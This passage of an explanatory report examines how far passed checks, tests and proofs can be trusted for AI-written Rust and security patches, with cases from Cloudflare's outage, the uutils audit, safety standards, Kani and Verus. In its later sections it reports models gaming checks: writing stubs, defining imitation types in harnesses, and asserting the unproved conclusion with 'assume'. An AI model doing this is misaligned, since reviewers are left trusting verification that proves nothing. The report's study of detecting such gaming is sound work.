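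Since the FLAWED experiment, OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, but 1Password's October revision still has results only for the two original models. 1Password has published its software and all 6,480 patches, so others can repeat the test. The closest thing to a retest is Shen and colleagues' work, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on different bugs. That model did only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8, and 67 of the 213 tasks were solved by none of the 11 agents tested. Raising the spending limit as much as fivefold barely helped. These results don't resolve Trail of Bits' objection about reasoning settings, because Shen and colleagues ran every model at medium effort.

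### More flaws found than fixed

These success rates matter more now that models find flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what Project Glasswing has found. Poireault, using an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, reports the state of the ledger on 2 November:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in total | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
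| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to developers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

So developers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's own dashboard showed a higher share on the same day, listing 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects, of which 629 (12%) had patches (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger's figure may be lower only because Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches.

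The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the ledger's 15 additional fixes since September as a sign of failure. The dashboard figure that VulnCheck quoted in September was 421 patched flaws, and by that measure developers fixed about 200 more in two months. Even at that rate, the existing backlog would take more than three years to clear.

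Some of the delay comes before anyone tries to write a patch. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has since let projects request scans and judge the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who asked for them in bulk. This shifts work to the developers, as Stenberg's experience with 19 false reports shows.

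Generating one patch for each of the 4,866 open flaws in the ledger would cost less than $14,000, based on the FLAWED study, where an attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. Someone would then have to find the wrong patches. About 2,000 would be wrong at the best success rate in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and about 3,600 at the rate in FLAWED, although these flaws may be easier to repair than those in either study. Accepting the patches unchecked could be worse than waiting. Markovic (2026) warns in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that attackers use published patches as a guide, and that a growing share of fixes later turn out to be incomplete.

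In the OpenSSF guide, Wheeler advises against presuming that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Wheeler expects models to do well when they are told what to fix and the repair is confined to one line or a few neighbouring ones. Models are weakest on complex flaws, and Mierczuk and colleagues doubt that using a model saves any work on these, because a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge the patch could often have written it. That is probably too pessimistic where running an exploit provides part of the check, as in P2Patch. Anthropic recommended that 1Password verify patches by running them instead of only reading them, and keep experts who know the code as the final reviewers for now.

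## What a passed check is worth in safety-relevant software

In January 2026 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that Rust is a perfect language for agents because a program that compiles is roughly correct. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's longtime designers, only partly agrees. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026), he writes that type systems "can show the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". He does say that strict types keep agents on track, and that agents need this because their tests are such poor evidence. The first few tests often pass, and then the next one fails in a way that shows the agent never understood the task.

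Matsakis's opinion is based on experience, without measurements. The experiment with early compiler feedback supports it, since only about two thirds of the translations that compiled also passed their tests. The question matters more as agents write more Rust. Matsakis quotes the engineer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

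A passed check supports a particular claim, and the table sets out what that claim is for the checks described so far.

| Check | What a pass supports | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker, including Rust's borrow checker | Safe code has no undefined behaviour on any path, if the unsafe code beneath it is sound | Wrong results, panics, leaks, errors behind unsafe blocks |
| Ban on unsafe code | This library contains no unsafe blocks | Unsound libraries that it calls, and everything the type checker misses |
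| Miri | The runs it executed had no undefined behaviour that Miri can detect | Other inputs and thread orders, most calls to C, wrong results |
| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the expectations |
| Differential fuzzing | Two versions agreed on the generated inputs | Faults that both versions share, rare inputs, effects that nobody compares |
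| Proof | The code meets its specification on every input, within stated bounds and assumptions | A wrong or incomplete specification, false assumptions |
| Human review | A person read the code and found no fault | Whatever that person overlooked or didn't know |

### How much a passed check adds

Suppose a share *q* of a model's patches is correct before any check. A correct patch passes the check with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. Then *qa* of all patches are correct and pass, and (1 − *q*)*b* are wrong and pass, so the share of accepted patches that are correct is

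*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

If *q* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, then out of 100 patches, all 60 correct ones pass and so do 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Correct patches therefore make up 60 of the 72 that pass, or 83%. If a second check has the same error rates but errs independently, it passes only 3.6 of those 12 wrong patches on average, which raises the share to 94%. If it errs on the same patches as the first check, all 12 pass again and the share stays at 83%.

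Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by *a*/*b*. Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 5 after the first check, and to about 17 after the independent second check. When a repair loop can pass a check without repairing anything, for instance by writing a stub, *b* approaches *a* and a pass barely changes the odds.

Brockman's rule could therefore hold without any help from the compiler. If a model gets 98% of its programs right, and correct programs always compile, then at least 98% of the programs that compile will be right. That rate would be due to the model's accuracy, and the remaining faults would be exactly the ones the compiler can't detect.

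Checks most often share an error when a model writes its own tests. The earlier patch, for example, cuts user names off at 64 bytes in a program that uses names to tell accounts apart. If a model treats truncation as correct, it will write a test that passes in a 100-byte name and checks that 64 bytes come back. The patch will pass that test, but two users whose names share the first 64 bytes can still end up sharing an account.

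Suppose half of the 40 wrong patches come from such misunderstandings, which the model's tests repeat, and the other half come from ordinary slips, 30% of which get past each set of tests.

| Checks | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tests by the same model | 26 | 70% |
| Two sets by the same model | 21.8 | 73% |
| Any number of sets by the same model | at least 20 | at most 75% |
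| Two independent checks | 3.6 | 94% |

Adding more tests from the same source soon stops helping. A test suite written earlier for another version of the program, as in the ports of Bun and Ladybird, is worth more because its author can't have shared the model's misreading of the code. A check by a fresh session of the same model falls between the two in value.

### Cloudflare's outage

On 18 November 2025, a large part of the web stopped working for about three hours because a Rust program panicked at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's detailed account (2025) doesn't attribute the fault to AI, but the outage shows how much harm a program can do without violating memory safety.

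Cloudflare's servers estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model that does this needs a file listing the traits it should consider, called features, and the servers load a new version of the file every few minutes. They reserve memory for 200 features, although about 60 were in use. That morning, a change to database permissions made some rows visible twice to the query that builds the file, because the query didn't specify which database it meant. The file grew past 200 features. In outline, the Rust code did this:

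```rust
let features = load_features(&file).unwrap();
```

`load_features` correctly returned an error. Rust's type system requires code to deal with a possible error, but it accepts a call to `unwrap()`, which panics if there is one. The program called `unwrap()` and panicked, and websites behind the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy returned error pages.

At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the servers received either a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and the team suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

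Miri would not have reported this panic as an error, but a lint rule against `unwrap()` would have flagged the line. A test with 201 features would have caught it too, but only if someone had anticipated that case.

The old proxy, which some customers still used, had the same problem and kept running. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors, and customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. Carrying on did less damage in this case, but the scores were wrong and no error page revealed it. A better program would have kept the last good file:

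```rust
let features = match load_features(&file) {
    Ok(new) => new,
    Err(_) => previous,    // and alert an engineer
};
```

This is essentially what Cloudflare's engineers did by hand to end the outage. The compiler accepts both versions, because the right one depends on what should happen when part of the system fails. For a car or a ventilator, someone has to decide that before anyone writes the code. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users.

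### The audit of Ubuntu's core utilities

The Rust versions of basic Linux commands, a project called uutils, give a broader sample of such faults. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had the security firm Zellic audit them before making them standard in a release with long-term support. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, the audit found 113 issues in two rounds. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes the severity of the 73 from the first round: seven were critical and 11 high. The 44 advisories mentioned earlier came mostly from this audit. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists them all, including these:

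| Command | What the Rust version did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod -R 000 /../` | Compared the path with `/` as text, so it didn't recognise the root directory | Removes all permissions from the whole system |
| `kill -1` | Read `-1` as a process number that stands for every visible process | Ends them all, where the GNU version asks for a process |
| `chmod -R` on many files | Reported success if the last file succeeded | A script assumes that secret files are protected when they aren't |
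| `comm` on text in an older encoding | Replaced every byte that isn't valid UTF-8 | Silently corrupts the output |

Differential fuzzing against the GNU versions could have found the last three. It would not have helped with the largest group, which involves timing. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* simplifies one from `install`, a command that copies a file into place:

```rust
fs::remove_file(to)?;
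let mut dest = File::create(to)?;
copy(from, &mut dest)?;
```

Between the first two lines, another user of the computer can create a link at the path `to` that points to the system's password file. `File::create` follows the link and, if an administrator is running the command, overwrites that file. The program behaves correctly in every test that doesn't include an attacker. The repair replaces `File::create` with a call that fails if anything already exists at the path. Rust's types can't express the danger because `to` has the same value on both lines, but the operating system looks up the path each time and the result can change.

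The auditors found no memory errors. As corrode says, that doesn't prove there are none, but GNU's release notes list buffer overflows and out-of-bounds reads in the C versions as late as 2026. Rust did remove the faults it is supposed to remove. The audit shows which faults can remain in a careful Rust project after it passes the compiler and the linter. It isn't evidence that models write worse code, because experienced programmers wrote these utilities.

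The repairs also took time. On 1 May, Funk found three of the faults still present in an up-to-date copy of Ubuntu 26.04. Funk contributes to the rival GNU version, but anyone could repeat Funk's commands. Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in 26.04 because of the timing faults and moved to the Rust versions in 26.10, as Holwerda (2026) reported in September in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*.

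In November the Rust utilities passed 684 of GNU's tests, or 95%, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust* (2026). The same article describes four newly published vulnerabilities, one rated 9.9 out of 10. The build process copied translated messages into the source code as quoted text. A translator could write a message that closed the quotation early, and the compiler would compile the rest as code. Reviewers check translations less closely than code, and the compiler accepted the injected code because it was valid Rust.

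### What safety standards ask for

Software is safety-critical if a malfunction can injure or kill people or harm the environment. Each industry has a standard for such software, with levels based on how much harm a failure could do. LeVasseur (2026) draws on interviews with engineers to explain these levels in *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?*. Requirements and costs rise with the level, so companies put the most critical logic into as little code as possible.

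| Standard | Field | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Cars | QM, then ASIL A to D |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to 4 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to C |

The standards differ in detail but require similar evidence. Suppose a car must brake if it is moving and either the driver presses the pedal or the radar detects an obstacle. The developers must write this requirement down, then link it to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this traceability. The links work in both directions, so they reveal requirements without tests and code that no requirement calls for. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must verify the result.

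The developers also have to measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here is the rule in Rust:

```rust
if speed > 0 && (pedal || obstacle) { brake(); }
```

Four tests are enough:

| Speed | Pedal | Obstacle | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
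| 10 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in speed, the first and third only in the pedal, and the last two only in the obstacle. All four tests pass with complete coverage. But if the software records reversing as a negative speed, a car rolling backwards at −2 does not brake, even though it is moving. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal a missing case. An independent tester who works from the word "moving" in the requirement has a fair chance of testing this case, while a model that derives its tests from the code probably doesn't.

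Finally, developers need evidence that a tool works if its mistakes could go unnoticed. This requirement, called tool qualification, applies to Rust compilers. According to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0*, the company's version of the Rust compiler, Ferrocene, is qualified up to ASIL D, SIL 3 and Class C. For aircraft, it supports certification up to level C, two levels below the highest. The certified part of Rust's core library reaches only ASIL B and SIL 2, and Ferrous Systems hasn't qualified `cargo`, the tool that normally builds Rust programs and downloads their libraries.

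Qualification concerns how well the compiler works, and a qualified compiler can still have bugs. Ferrocene 26.05.0 builds on ordinary Rust releases up to 1.95, so it presumably contains the 11-year-old flaw in the borrow checker that became known in October. Qualification also doesn't establish whether a program brakes at the right moment.

Engineers still find the Rust compiler useful. One who builds mobile robots certified to SIL 2 told LeVasseur's team that it does about 90% of the checks they used to do with separate tools. A medical company runs Rust in intensive care units. But there is less support at higher safety levels. Developers working at those levels avoid outside libraries or rewrite them, and the compiler can't measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). An earlier implementation of MC/DC measurement disappeared because nobody was responsible for maintaining it,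 and the Rust Project made a new one a goal for 2026.

The standards contain little about code written by language models. DO-178C dates from 2011 and the current edition of ISO 26262 from 2018. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions, among other subjects, but it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. LeVasseur's six recommendations for Rust don't cover AI-written code, and the OpenSSF guide discussed above is about security rather than safety.

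DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A model that proposes patches therefore wouldn't need to be qualified if its patches went through the same verification as a person's code. It would need to be if it replaced the required reviewer, and it is hard to see how anyone could qualify a system that gives different answers to the same question. So a model can make code much cheaper to write, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the required evidence, which is most of the cost at the top levels.

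### Proofs with Kani

A proof can cover inputs that no test reaches. Kani, a tool for Rust, turns a program into a logical formula in which the inputs are unknowns. A solver then looks for values that cause a memory error or a panic. Any values it finds serve as a test case. If none exist, the program has no such errors within a fixed number of loop iterations.

Kani needs a harness, a small function that calls the code with unknown values. This one is simplified from an example for a PDF library:

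```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_decoder() {
    let n = kani::any_where(|n: &usize| *n < 10);
    let data = any_bytes(n);    // n bytes of any value
    utf16be_to_string_lossy(&data);
}
```

The harness covers every input of up to nine bytes, about 4.7 × 10²¹ of them. The library's decoder splits its input into pairs of bytes and reads both bytes of each pair:

```rust
data.chunks(2).map(|w| u16::from_be_bytes([w[0], w[1]]))
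```

If the number of bytes is odd, the last chunk has only one byte and `w[1]` panics. The library's existing test used ten bytes and passed. Bun's port panicked in the same way on a leftover byte.

In *HarnessLLM*, Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) used GPT-4.1 to generate such harnesses from existing tests. The model takes a test, removes its assertion and replaces its constants with unknown values. The system then compiles the harness and returns any errors to the model, up to ten times. It produced 294 harnesses from 494 tests in nine libraries, and all 294 compiled. On average, each took 145 seconds and cost three cents. Kani's own generator succeeded on 41% of the same cases.

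A harness that compiles can still be useless. When the model couldn't build a value of a complicated type, it sometimes defined an imitation of that type, and Kani would have checked the imitation instead of the real one. The system rejects this kind of stub by comparing every definition with those in the library.

The harnesses exposed six bugs, all in the PDF library, and its developers have fixed five. The researchers describe all six as memory-safety bugs, but the one above is a panic, because Rust checks the index before it reads. The harnesses found nothing in the other eight libraries, but that is weaker evidence than the word "proof" suggests. In the command that the researchers show for the PDF bug, Kani ignored runs in which a loop repeats more often than the limit allows. The harnesses also call functions only in the patterns that the tests already use, so they would miss a fault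 like the one in `ssh2` unless a test made the harmful pair of calls. Because the assertions are gone, a decoder that returned the wrong text would also pass.

### Proving the wrong thing

Verus, another proof tool for Rust, can check what a function returns. The programmer adds a contract, in which `requires` states what inputs the function accepts and `ensures` what it promises in return. A solver then tries to prove that the code keeps the promise for every accepted input, with no limit on loops. Here is a contract for a function that should return the larger of two numbers:

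```rust
fn larger(a: u32, b: u32) -> (r: u32)
    ensures r >= a, r >= b
{
    u32::MAX
}
```

Verus accepts this function, although it always returns the largest value its type allows. The intended function would satisfy the contract, but the contract is too weak because it doesn't require the result to be one of the two inputs. Adding `r == a || r == b` makes Verus reject the code.

A model can also avoid the proof altogether. Verus has an `assume` statement, which makes it accept a claim without proof, much as `any` makes TypeScript accept a value. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model that had to prove that a function correctly determines whether every number in a list is below a threshold. After the loop, the model wrote:

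```rust
assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
```

That statement is the conclusion to be proved. It is true of this function, but Verus would also have accepted it if the loop had skipped the first number. A tool can find such statements by comparing the program before and after the model's edit. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports a less visible version of this problem, in which proofs rely on helper functions that nobody has verified and Verus still reports success.

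A contract that is merely wrong is harder to detect. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13,716 pieces of code with contracts and proofs, which five models had generated for 762 tasks. Of those that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the contract isn't empty, that it gives the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and that Verus can prove it equivalent to a reference contract. One function had to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so it allowed the answer [9] for the lists [1, 2] and [3].

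Some of the other 57.7% were correct too. A failed attempt to prove two contracts equivalent doesn't show that they differ. In 84% of the cases that failed this comparison, Verus couldn't prove that the generated contract requires no more of the code than the reference does. A contract that requires more may still be safe, since Verus has already proved that the code meets it. Reviewers also examined 61 suspicious references and found that 36 were probably defective. After they corrected one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent.

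The sample inputs and outputs also came from the references, so a faulty reference makes both checks err on the same patches. The two checks still caught different things. The samples rejected 23.6% of the accepted contracts, and Verus proved only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to their references.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from mathematics of a specification error that is easy to miss. Researchers asked a model to formalize the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

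Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real. They also warn about proofs about a separate model of a program rather than the program's code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook method. That model passed every check but had little to do with the database's code. Kani and Verus avoid this problem because they work on the Rust code itself.

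The operating-system kernel seL4 shows that good specifications are possible. It has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification on every input. Experts spent years on the proof. Language models now do much of the proof work, so most of the remaining effort is deciding what to prove.

Some requirements may never have a formal version. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on a form, since no formula defines "prominently". Matsakis also points out that proofs take time, and that developers won't wait for one if a mistake would do less harm than the delay. For such cases Matsakis wrote a tool that provides something like the traceability in safety standards. Developers write requirements into the documentation, and for each one an agent has to record why the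 code meets it and which functions and tests it relied on. If any of these change, the build fails until an agent reviews the reasoning again.

The tool can check that the record exists and is up to date, but not that the reasoning is right. An agent that misread the requirement will probably write a convincing explanation of the wrong code. Matsakis expects other agents to find such mistakes when they reread the records, and has the agents ask a person before changing a requirement.
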